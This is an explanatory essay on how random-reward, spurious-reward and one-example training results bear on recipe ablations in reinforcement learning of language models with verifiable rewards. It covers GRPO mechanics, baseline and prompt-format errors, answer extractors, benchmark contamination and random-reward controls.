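# What Random-Reward and One-Example Training Show About Recipe Ablations in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

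## Recipe ablations and two explanations of a training gain

Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions and updates the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers apply reinforcement learning to language models after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The model that enters reinforcement learning is called the base model.

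In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier checks each answer against a known correct one and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of an open training pipeline in which a verifier replaced the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the alternative, a learned reward, in which a trained model such as a preference model or a language-model judge gives a score that approximates a judgment of the answer.

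Setting up RLVR requires many choices, and researchers often make them by trying variants on one base model and keeping whichever scores best on a mathematics test. But a test score can rise for two different reasons, and only one of them involves learning from the reward.

### From prompt to update

A training step starts with a prompt. One prompt used in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) is a competition problem that requires counting the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model writes several complete responses, called rollouts, which differ because it samples each token from a probability distribution. One rollout may factor the equation, and another may start listing cases and lose count. The verifier extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the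 correct answer, 117. It does not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the same reward of 1 as a careful derivation. An update then changes the model's parameters to make some rollouts more probable and others less, and the updated model writes the next batch.

Most of the studies on this subject compute the update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason why GRPO usually needs many samples per prompt: a rollout's score has meaning only relative to its peers. That relative score is the advantage. For a group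 of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Each token receives its rollout's advantage, including tokens in a mistaken step that didn't make the answer wrong. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

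The formula's only inputs are the four rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define a random reward as a fair coin flip that is independent of both prompt and response. If four coin flips came out 1, 0, 0, 1, the advantages would be the same +1, −1, −1, +1, and the update would be just as large. The only difference would be that a positive advantage was no longer linked to a correct answer.

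The advantages then enter the clipped objective. Token t of rollout i contributes

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

The objective J averages these contributions over the tokens of each rollout and then over the G rollouts, and training tries to increase its expected value. The ratio ρ is the probability that the current parameters θ give to a token, divided by its probability under the parameters that wrote the rollout. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is commonly 0.2. (The original GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.)

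Clipping stops the push on a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the direction of the advantage, but still lets training reverse a move in the wrong direction. In the group of four, suppose that a token in the first rollout, with advantage +1, has become 1.3 times as probable as it was. The smaller of 1.3 and 1.2 is 1.2, a constant, so raising the token's probability further gains nothing. If a token in the second rollout, with advantage −1, has fallen to 0.7 times its old probability, the smaller of −0.7 and −0.8 is −0.8, also a constant, and the downward push stops. If that second token had instead risen to 1.3 times its old probability, the smaller of −1.3 and −1.2 would be −1.3, which still varies with the ratio, so the downward push would continue.

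*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping limits an incentive but puts no hard bound on the update. Clipping also has no effect while the current parameters are still those that generated the rollouts, since every ratio is then 1. The original DeepSeekMath run made a single update per batch of rollouts, so clipping should have had no effect there. Later recipes often make several updates per batch, and clipping matters in those that do.

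### What a recipe ablation compares

A recipe is the full set of training choices other than the base model, including the loss, the clipping range, the group size, the prompt wording and the filter that decides which problems stay in the data. A recipe ablation is an experiment that changes one of these choices, holds the rest fixed and compares the results.

*DAPO* (2025) contains a well-known example. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, on mathematics problems. The team started with plain GRPO, added one technique at a time, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for school students, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

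| Recipe | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Overlong filtering excludes rollouts that hit the length limit, and the soft punishment subtracts more reward as a rollout gets closer to that limit. The token-level loss gives every token equal weight, whereas the objective above gives every rollout equal weight. Dynamic sampling replaces prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, because those rollouts have zero advantage.

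Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The team's reason was that the limit is proportional to a token's old probability. At ε = 0.2 a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive stops, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which is no ceiling at all. (This asymmetry also bears on what clipping does when the reward is random.)

Each row adds a technique to those above it, so its gain depends on them. Dynamic sampling added eight points to a recipe that already had the other four techniques, and it might add more or less by itself. Other ablations start from the same recipe each time. In *LineupRL* (2026), a study of models that write captions for time series, each setting changes only one component of the main recipe and is trained once, with one seed (the number that fixes a run's random draws). With one run per setting, a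 small difference could be due to chance. More seeds would settle that, but they would not show why one recipe beats another.

Researchers run ablations because testing every combination at full scale would be too expensive. They find the better setting on a model that is cheap to train and responsive, then use it elsewhere. The DAPO team worked only on mathematics but described its algorithm as one that "can be readily transferred to other tasks". The responsive model is very often a Qwen model, which *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the de facto choice for open RLVR research. This practice assumes that one recipe's advantage over another comes from the recipe itself, not from its combination with a particular base model.

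### Elicitation and reward-driven learning

Elicitation is a gain that comes from making the model use an existing skill more often. A gain from reward-driven learning depends on the reward being higher for better responses than for worse ones.

A hypothetical example shows why test accuracy is compatible with either explanation. A model tries half the problems by setting up an equation, which is right 60% of the time, and half by guessing from the pattern, which is right 30% of the time, so it scores 45%. Training could raise the score to 57% by moving the model to equations on 90% of problems, without making either method more accurate. Training could also raise it to 57% by using the verifier's feedback to increase the accuracy of the equation method to 84%, without changing how often the model uses each method. The benchmark shows a gain of 12 points in both cases.

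The two labels overlap. In this example, a verifier would reward the equation method twice as often as the guesses, so an informative reward could itself cause the shift towards equations. The gain would then be both elicitation and reward-driven learning. Comparing recipes requires knowing whether the shift would also have happened under rewards that carried no information about correctness.

Both explanations seem to apply to the DeepSeekMath experiments. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy under majority voting, which scores the most common of several sampled answers, but did not raise pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The DeepSeek team concluded that training seemed to make correct answers the model could already produce more likely, without improving its fundamental abilities. But the reward came from a model trained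 on judgments of correctness, so it was informative and could have selected those answers.

Clay and colleagues built a toy case in which the reward clearly determines the outcome. They trained models to produce one exact film quotation and at first rewarded only the complete string. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, learned the task after some 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B, at about 0.5%, never learned it, since a behaviour that never appears in the rollouts is never rewarded. When they gave partial credit for coming close, reinforcement learning could teach behaviours that had almost no probability at the start. So reward-driven learning does happen, at least on a small task with a reward designed to guide the model step by step.

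Which of the two explanations dominates may also depend on the amount of training. In May 2025 Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that he saw much small-scale, open RLVR work as partly about formatting. He called the general view the "Elicitation Theory of post-training" and expected it to weaken as laboratories spent far more computation on reinforcement learning. If he is right, the gains in a short academic ablation run may have a different source from those in the large run it is meant to guide.

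The starting score also does not show how much a correct reward can improve a model. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. The size of a training gain depends on both the recipe and the base model, and an ablation on one base model measures only their combined effect.

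### The argument against reading ablations at face value

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, against 29.1 for correct rewards. Training on a single problem with its correct answer raised it by 26.0 points. From findings of this kind one can build an argument about recipe ablations:

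1. On some base models, uninformative rewards produce much of the gain that correct rewards produce.
2. Accuracy on those models can therefore move without reward information.
3. A difference between two recipes on such a model may then reflect how well each recipe elicits existing skill.
4. Such a difference does not by itself license a conclusion about settings where reward information matters.

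The argument starts from the empirical claim that some language models become more accurate when trained with random rewards. Researchers dispute which models do this and why, but the argument needs only that some do and that people run ablations on them. It follows almost immediately that accuracy can change without information from the reward. Mao and colleagues prove a formal version of this. If each reward is an independent coin flip and nothing else in training uses the verifier, replacing the verifier doesn't change the distribution of training runs, so any improvement under that procedure happens without the reward indicating which answers are correct.

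Most of the doubt arises in going from gains to differences between recipes. Elicitation could be large without distorting an ablation, because a comparison subtracts one gain from another. Suppose recipe A gains 25 points and recipe B gains 21, and treat each gain as the sum of an elicited part and a part learned from the reward. If elicitation supplies 18 points under both recipes, it cancels, and the four-point difference comes entirely from learning from the reward. If elicitation supplies 20 points under A and 16 under B, learning from the reward supplies five points under both, and the difference comes entirely from elicitation. An ablation that measures only the total gains can't distinguish these two cases.

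There is some reason to expect elicitation to vary with the recipe, because the clipping range and the number of updates per batch affect how far token probabilities move, whatever the source of the rewards. But these effects don't establish how much elicitation differs between any two given recipes, so the premise needs the word "may".

The final premise is also narrower than it might sound. A team that plans to train the same Qwen model on similar problems can use the winning recipe without caring where the gain comes from, since bringing out existing skill is useful. The source matters when the next run uses a base model that rarely produces the wanted behaviour, or a reward whose content must lead the model to new behaviour. The recipe may still make good use of such a reward, but an ablation that selected it for bringing out existing skill doesn't show that it will.

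This evidence supports the claim that recipe ablations on such models *can* measure elicitation, but the results of Shao and colleagues do not establish the stronger claim that they *mostly* do. Testing the stronger claim requires comparing recipes under a fixed, uninformative reward, whereas their main experiments compare rewards under a fixed recipe. They did compare random-reward training with and without clipping, but a test of clipping alone cannot show what most recipe ablations measure. In the plain-language summary of *Spurious Rewards*, they recommend baselines with uninformative rewards as diagnostic controls, which is sensible even if only the weaker claim holds.

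An ablation in *VeriLogic* (2026), a study of logical reasoning with Qwen3-8B, shows the limits of a random-reward control. On formalized versions of the test problems, the model scored 90.00% before reinforcement learning and 92.70% after GRPO with the real reward. A matched run with random rewards reached 91.94%, a gain of 1.94 points compared with 2.70 with the real reward. The remaining 0.76 points are hard to interpret because the sampling error of each score is around 0.6 points on 1,700 test questions. A modified version of GRPO, which assigns separate advantages to separate reasoning paths, reached 93.67%. This is 0.97 points above plain GRPO, the kind of difference between recipes that people carry over to other training runs. The random-reward run for plain GRPO cannot explain this difference, because that would also require a random-reward run of the modified version.

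## Checking the starting score and the test set

A control run with random rewards takes about as much compute as the training run it checks. It takes less compute to check whether the evaluation scored the base model fairly and whether the model had already seen the test problems, so these checks come first. A gain is the difference between two scores, so a starting score that is 15 points too low can add 15 points to the gain. If the test problems were in the pre-training data, training may only have made the model better at recalling them.

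Both recipes in an ablation start from the same understated score, but they can differ in how quickly they fix the fault that caused it. If a base model loses 15 points by writing its answers in the wrong format, a recipe that corrects the format within 50 steps will look better than one that needs 200, even if it is no better at anything else.

### Prompts and chat templates

Chat models receive messages in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where each turn begins and ends. Instruction-tuned models were trained on text in this format, but base models generally weren't, and the template can lower their scores a lot. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of the problems without the template and 50.6% with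 it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.6% to 40.0%. The instruction-tuned versions of these two models lost at most 1.4 points.

In the main experiment of Shao and colleagues, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 70.8%, slightly below what the untrained model scores without the template. Wu and colleagues repeated the training, saw the same pattern, and concluded that the model's apparent gains were largely adaptation to the template.

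The wording of the prompt matters too. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen's default prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, which many scoring programs search for. Another prompt puts the words "Math Problem:" before the question. A third came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open RLVR project, and a fourth from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a 2025 study of evaluation practice by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The fifth was a paragraph of lorem ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text.

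| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Responses with a parsable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| *A Sober Look* | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Lorem ipsum | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The filler text scored 19.4 points higher than the default prompt, a gain almost as large as that from training with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanied the Spurious Rewards paper, notes that this kind of sensitivity leads different papers to report different baselines for the same model. A single starting score is therefore not very reliable. Other arbitrary passages did not always help, so lorem ipsum should not become a standard prompt.

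Formatting explains only part of the spread. If every unparsable response counts as wrong, the model was right in about 63% of its parsable responses under the default prompt and about 82% under the filler text, so the prompts must also have changed how it solved the problems. One likely change is how often it wrote Python code in its reasoning. When Shao and colleagues forced each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose to 64.4%. But a prompt that suits one base model can greatly understate what another can do. The same sentence cut Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

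A better prompt might also raise the trained model's score, in which case the gain would remain. Shao and colleagues tested this by using the same prompt in training and evaluation. The model started at 49.4% with the default prompt, 55.8% with "Math Problem:" and 63.2% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, but it converged to similar scores with all three. The choice of prompt therefore changed the size of the gain by up to 14 points.

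### Claimed and corrected baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, a paper on one-example training and three papers that reward a model for its own confidence. The essay compared each paper's starting score with the official figure from Qwen or the standardized one from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, rather than re-evaluating the models. In most of the seven papers, the starting score was so far below these figures that the effect of the training was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly evaluated untrained one.

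Chandak and colleagues attribute the low scores to ordinary evaluation settings such as answer format, parsing, sampling temperature (how randomly each token is chosen) and limits on output length. Some scores are also lower because the prompt contains no worked examples. They concede that comparing a trained model without such examples to an untrained model with them is not entirely fair, but argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat a baseline that needs no training. A summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, gives an example from one of the confidence papers. That paper's base model had scored badly on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, because it did not follow the original answer format. With boxed answers, the untrained model outscored the trained one.

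For *Spurious Rewards*, the correction raises the starting score from 49.4% to 64.3%. The table below also gives a second correction, based on the scores Wu and colleagues measured without a chat template.

| Model | Starting score claimed by Shao and colleagues (%) | Corrected score (%) | Shortfall (points) | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 14.9 | Chandak and colleagues |
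| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 72.2 | 22.8 | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 67.6 | 26.0 | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 43.6 | 6.8 | Wu and colleagues |

If the trained scores stay as published, a starting score of 64.3% cuts the random-reward gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the correct-reward gain from 29.1 to 14.2. Researchers at the chip company Graphcore, who reviewed the work of Shao and colleagues, also noted that the corrected baseline does not account for the whole gain. With a starting score of 72.2%, the random-reward gain becomes a loss of 1.4 points and the correct-reward gain falls to 6.3.

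These subtractions are rough because the two scores come from different evaluations. Running both the untrained and the trained model under the better settings would resolve this, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask for the release of model weights and individual responses. Under either correction, correct rewards still show a gain and random rewards do not. The shortfall is also much larger for the two Qwen base models than for the Llama model. Training therefore had more to correct in the models best known for improving under spurious rewards, which may be one reason they improved. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues also warn that large gains on Qwen models can arise without "genuine capability improvements".

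### Where the answer extractor looks

A score also depends on the answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in the model's text. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied the extractor's effect on benchmarks outside mathematics. Developers often cite gains on these benchmarks as a sign that training on mathematics has improved general reasoning.

One test question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ends its response by stating in plain text that the correct answer is B. After RLVR on mathematics, the model gives the same answer but puts it in a LaTeX box. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the untrained model wrong and the trained model right.

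Lyu scored the same responses twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. The difference between the two measured gains is the format gain. The headline figure divides the total format gain by the total reported gain:

$$\text{format share}=\frac{\sum\,(g_{\text{reported}}-g_{\text{fixed}})}{\sum g_{\text{reported}}}$$

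Here g is the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's. The sum runs over 46 comparisons, each for one combination of model pair, benchmark, prompt and public extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor, so the format share was 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

The 82% is therefore a share of the gain measured with these extractors on three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge) for four 7B models from the SimpleRL releases. It isn't a share of any published gain, because Lyu generated new responses with new prompts and chose which extractors to apply. The pool also excludes comparisons without a clearly positive gain or with too few readable answers. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the share to 75%. When language models replaced the fixed extractor on a sample of the responses,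 the share was 77%.

The result depends heavily on the extractor used to measure the gain. The share was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only boxes, but 56% for Qwen's own extractor, which also searches the text for letters. On one set of ARC-Challenge responses, the measured gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractors, 9.8 with the fixed extractor and 1.0 with Qwen's.

The format share may also depend on the model or the recipe. For Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, it was only 2.1%, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked and the trained model rarely boxed answers unless asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, so box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. The 82% figure therefore can't be used to discount a gain on MATH-500. It is more relevant to the claim that a recipe's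 benefits extend beyond mathematics.

### Testing whether the model has seen the problems

A gain can be measured fairly and still come from contamination, meaning that the pre-training data included test problems or their answers. Alibaba has not published Qwen's pre-training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues gave the model only the first part of each test problem and let it continue. They counted how often it reproduced the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer.

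One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B, given the same words, invented a question about divisors.

The next table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

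| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60 | 21.20 | 43.60 | 3.80 |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.17 | 33.73 | 48.19 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.00 | 13.33 | 33.33 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MinervaMath (272 problems) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100 problems) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

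These numbers are hard to explain without contamination. Llama would complete more of the problems if their endings were easy to guess, and Qwen would complete some AIME 2025 problems if it were just good at predicting mathematical text. The DAPO team ran its ablation on AIME 2024, one of the affected benchmarks, but used a 32B model that Wu and colleagues did not test. Among the Qwen3 base models, exact completion of MATH-500 problems rose with model size, from 21.8% at 4B to 43.6% at 14B.

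Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of the text, compared with 72.2% when given all of it. On AIME 2024, it scored 13.33%, or four problems out of 30, whether it was given the whole problem or only the first 40%.

The comparison with Llama3.1-8B is weaker than it looks. The model answered only 2.4% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, but it managed only 1.6% on the complete ones under the same settings. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison because it answered 43.6% of the complete problems correctly. It also answered 15.0% of the shortened ones, which suggests that even a model outside the Qwen family can guess or recall a fair number of answers. With 40% of the text missing, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters of its accuracy and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct kept about a third.

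The test can miss contamination if it is run with a chat template or on a post-trained model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the shortened problems without the chat template but only 20.2% with it. Later training can also hide contamination: Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 problems, while the post-trained Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8%. The test should therefore use the base model without its template. Even then, a low completion rate doesn't prove that the benchmark is uncontaminated, because a model might have memorized a solution without being able to reproduce the question.

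### RandomCalculation

To see what rewards do without contamination, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Their benchmark, RandomCalculation, starts from the integers 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with i operations, the generator takes an earlier expression with j operations and another with i − 1 − j, and joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, in random order. Repeating this up to 20 operations gave 20 sets of 1,000 problems each. One five-step problem is

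$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

and its answer is 8586.00036544592. Models almost never match so many decimals, so a verifier that paid only for exact answers would give almost no positive rewards. The team instead paid for closeness. If a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

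$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\varepsilon},1\right)$$

An answer of 8586 to the problem above scores about 0.9998, even though it leaves out the small middle term. An answer of 8500, which is 1% too low, scores about 0.495, because the absolute error receives its maximum penalty, half of the total, and the relative error adds almost nothing.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 for training and 300 for validation. It compared four rewards.

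| Reward | What earns a high reward | Result on RandomCalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A number close to the true answer | Steady improvement, past the best of 16 samples from the untrained model |
| Random | A fair coin flip | Unstable, with marginal gains at most |
| Majority-vote incorrect | A match with a wrong answer that the model itself often gives | Unstable, with marginal gains at most |
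| Inverted | A wrong answer | Rapid collapse |

On MATH-500, by contrast, both random rewards and majority-vote incorrect rewards had clearly raised the same model's accuracy. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did worse on RandomCalculation, where correct rewards did not raise its score above the best of its own 16 samples and spurious rewards lowered it below its starting score.

### How much contamination explains

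Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason spurious rewards help Qwen on MATH-500. They reason that if strong mathematical ability were the cause, the same rewards would also work on a clean benchmark. Results from Shao and colleagues fit this view. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025, which was released after the model, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each set has only 30 problems, so the smaller changes mean little.

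But MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than contamination. A model that knows several methods for solving competition problems can improve by switching to its best one, while long arithmetic expressions leave much less choice of method. If random rewards fail on RandomCalculation, the reason could therefore be that the model has no memorized answers to retrieve, or that it has no better method to switch to. The RandomCalculation experiment also used a graded reward and a different, smaller training set. The experiment alone doesn't rule out strong mathematical ability as the cause of the gains on MATH-500.

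The mechanism that Wu and colleagues propose leaves the same question open. They argue that clipping under random rewards favours tokens that are already probable, because the probabilities of these tokens cannot rise far enough to reach the upper clipping limit. They found that Qwen gives high probabilities to the digits of its MATH-500 answers, while the probabilities it gives to the digits of its ten-step answers are more scattered. But the mechanism would work equally well if the model's confidence came from skill.

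They also compared responses from before and after training, using a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. After random-reward training, the similarity was 0.601 on MATH-500 and 0.251 on ten-step arithmetic, and they interpreted the higher figure as a sign of recall. But on both benchmarks, responses stayed more similar to the originals after training with random rewards than with correct rewards (0.555 and 0.193). The model could not have memorized the arithmetic problems, so this difference is not specific to memorization.

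Other evidence suggests that the model is not only recalling answers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when they change the numbers in common benchmark problems, which memorized answers would not allow. The model may instead have memorized a type of solution, because it stops writing code when the same problem is told with a different story. Gains on synthetic problems are even harder to explain by contamination. Wu and colleagues found small, unstable gains on RandomCalculation under random rewards, which they attributed to learning the answer format. The synthetic-arithmetic experiments of Mao and colleagues, which belong with the random-reward control, raise the same difficulty. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, connects the conflicting findings to how well the model and the task match, a broader explanation than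 leaked test problems.

The most plausible explanation for the jump in score on MATH-500 is a combination of contamination and a poor starting format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gives high probability to many correct answers, some of them memorized, but the template keeps it from producing them in a form that scores. Training fixes the form, which raises the score. This would also explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gains so little from the same training, since it too shows signs of contamination but already handles the template. It is still unclear how much of the jump comes from memorized answers and how much from general skill.

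### The order of the checks

The extractor is a sensible thing to check first, because every later score depends on it and the check needs only stored responses. The check is to rescore those responses, from both the base and trained models, with a second extractor that accepts answers in more than one form. If the base model's score rises much more than the trained model's, the reported gain was partly a change in answer format.

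The next check is to run the base model under several prompts, with and without the chat template, and to look at the exact text it receives. Qwen2.5-Math's template inserts a default system prompt when the researcher supplies none. A result fails this check if an untrained score approaches the trained one. Recalculating the gain then requires running the trained model under the same alternative settings.

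The next step is the partial-prompt test, run on the base model without its template. If a benchmark is contaminated, the model's completion rate is high on it but near zero on newer benchmarks of the same kind. In that case, the gain should be measured again on problems written after the model's release. A gain on AIME 2024 that disappears on AIME 2025 is a warning sign, but the newer set may be harder, and 30 problems are too few to measure small differences reliably. Training on generated problems comes last because it requires new runs. If a recipe improves results on the old benchmark but not on the generated problems, the cause may be memorization or the difference between the two tasks.

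In a recipe ablation, each of these checks has to cover every recipe, since training with one may fix the model's format or bring out memorized answers faster than training with another. If recipe A beats recipe B by four points on MATH-500 under the default prompt, but by only one point when both trained models are given a better prompt, then most of A's advantage was in handling the default prompt. A team whose base model already handles its prompt well has little reason to expect the other three points.

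## Running a random-reward control

A random-reward control repeats a training run with the same base model, problems, prompt, loss, learning rate and number of steps, but replaces the verifier's score for each rollout with a coin flip. If the model still improves, it does so without a reward that favors correct answers.

### What a coin flip rules out

Suppose two teams run the control with the same base model and the same random draws. One team has a working verifier and the other has a broken one that accepts only wrong answers. Both models write the same first batch of rollouts, since they start from the same parameters. The coin flips match, so the updates match, so the second batch matches too, and this continues until training ends. Mao and colleagues prove their theorem with this argument. The theorem also covers each single reward:

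$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, Cₜ is whether the response is correct, Xₜ is the prompt and Hₜ is the training history. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who knows the prompt and the history learns nothing about whether the response is correct by seeing its reward.

The theorem leaves open how much the information in the prompts matters. Mao and colleagues tested this by replacing the questions with random tokens. They took a late checkpoint of OLMo-2 that scored 20.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems and trained it with random rewards under 32 seeds. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the scores of 16 of the 32 runs changed by more than ten points, up or down, and the best run finished at 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run's score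 changed by that much. The instruction made the model more responsive to training, but the mean final score with it was 17.5%, three points below the starting score.

The theorem also doesn't cover decisions for which researchers use the answer key outside the training loop. Choosing the best of eight finished runs adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the correct answers, but in one group of eight runs that choice would make the difference between a final score of 77.5% and one of 2.5%.

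Nor does the theorem predict whether accuracy will rise or fall. With a fair coin, swapping every 0 and 1 in a group reverses every advantage, and both versions are equally likely, so the average gradient is zero. Individual gradients are not zero. For a group of G rollouts, Mao and colleagues derive their covariance as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F$$

where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how sensitive the model's response probabilities are to each change in its parameters. Training with random rewards is therefore something like a random walk that takes larger steps in the directions to which the model's outputs are most sensitive. Such a walk can change average accuracy even though its average step is zero, because a step in one direction may gain more than the opposite step loses. It may also lose more than the opposite step gains. (The derivation ignores clipping and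 the optimizer, both of which alter the steps in practice.)

### Five rewards on one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, an open set of mathematics problems. They changed only the reward and, for the incorrect-label condition, the selection of problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
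|---|---|---|
| Correct | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers sampled before training | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | The majority answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A fair coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty `\boxed{}` expression | +13.8 |

Only the coin-flip reward is completely independent of the response. The format reward reinforces a format that the scoring program requires, and the incorrect-label reward favours answers that the model is already likely to give. A gain under either of these two rewards shows that correct labels were unnecessary, but the reward may still have contributed to the gain.

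The exact probability of a random reward seems to matter little. Shao and colleagues found similar improvements when they gave a reward with probability 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7, although the speed of improvement varied. At a probability of 0, every advantage is zero, and the model didn't change. The result at 0.001 is surprising because, with 16 rollouts per prompt, only about 1.6% of groups would contain any reward.

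The table gives no ranges across seeds, so differences of two or three points between rewards mean little. An earlier version of the abstract, which Chandak and colleagues quoted in their critique, gave gains of 16.4 points for the format reward and 24.6 for incorrect labels. The understated starting score inflates all five gains, but it affects their ranking less because the runs share it.

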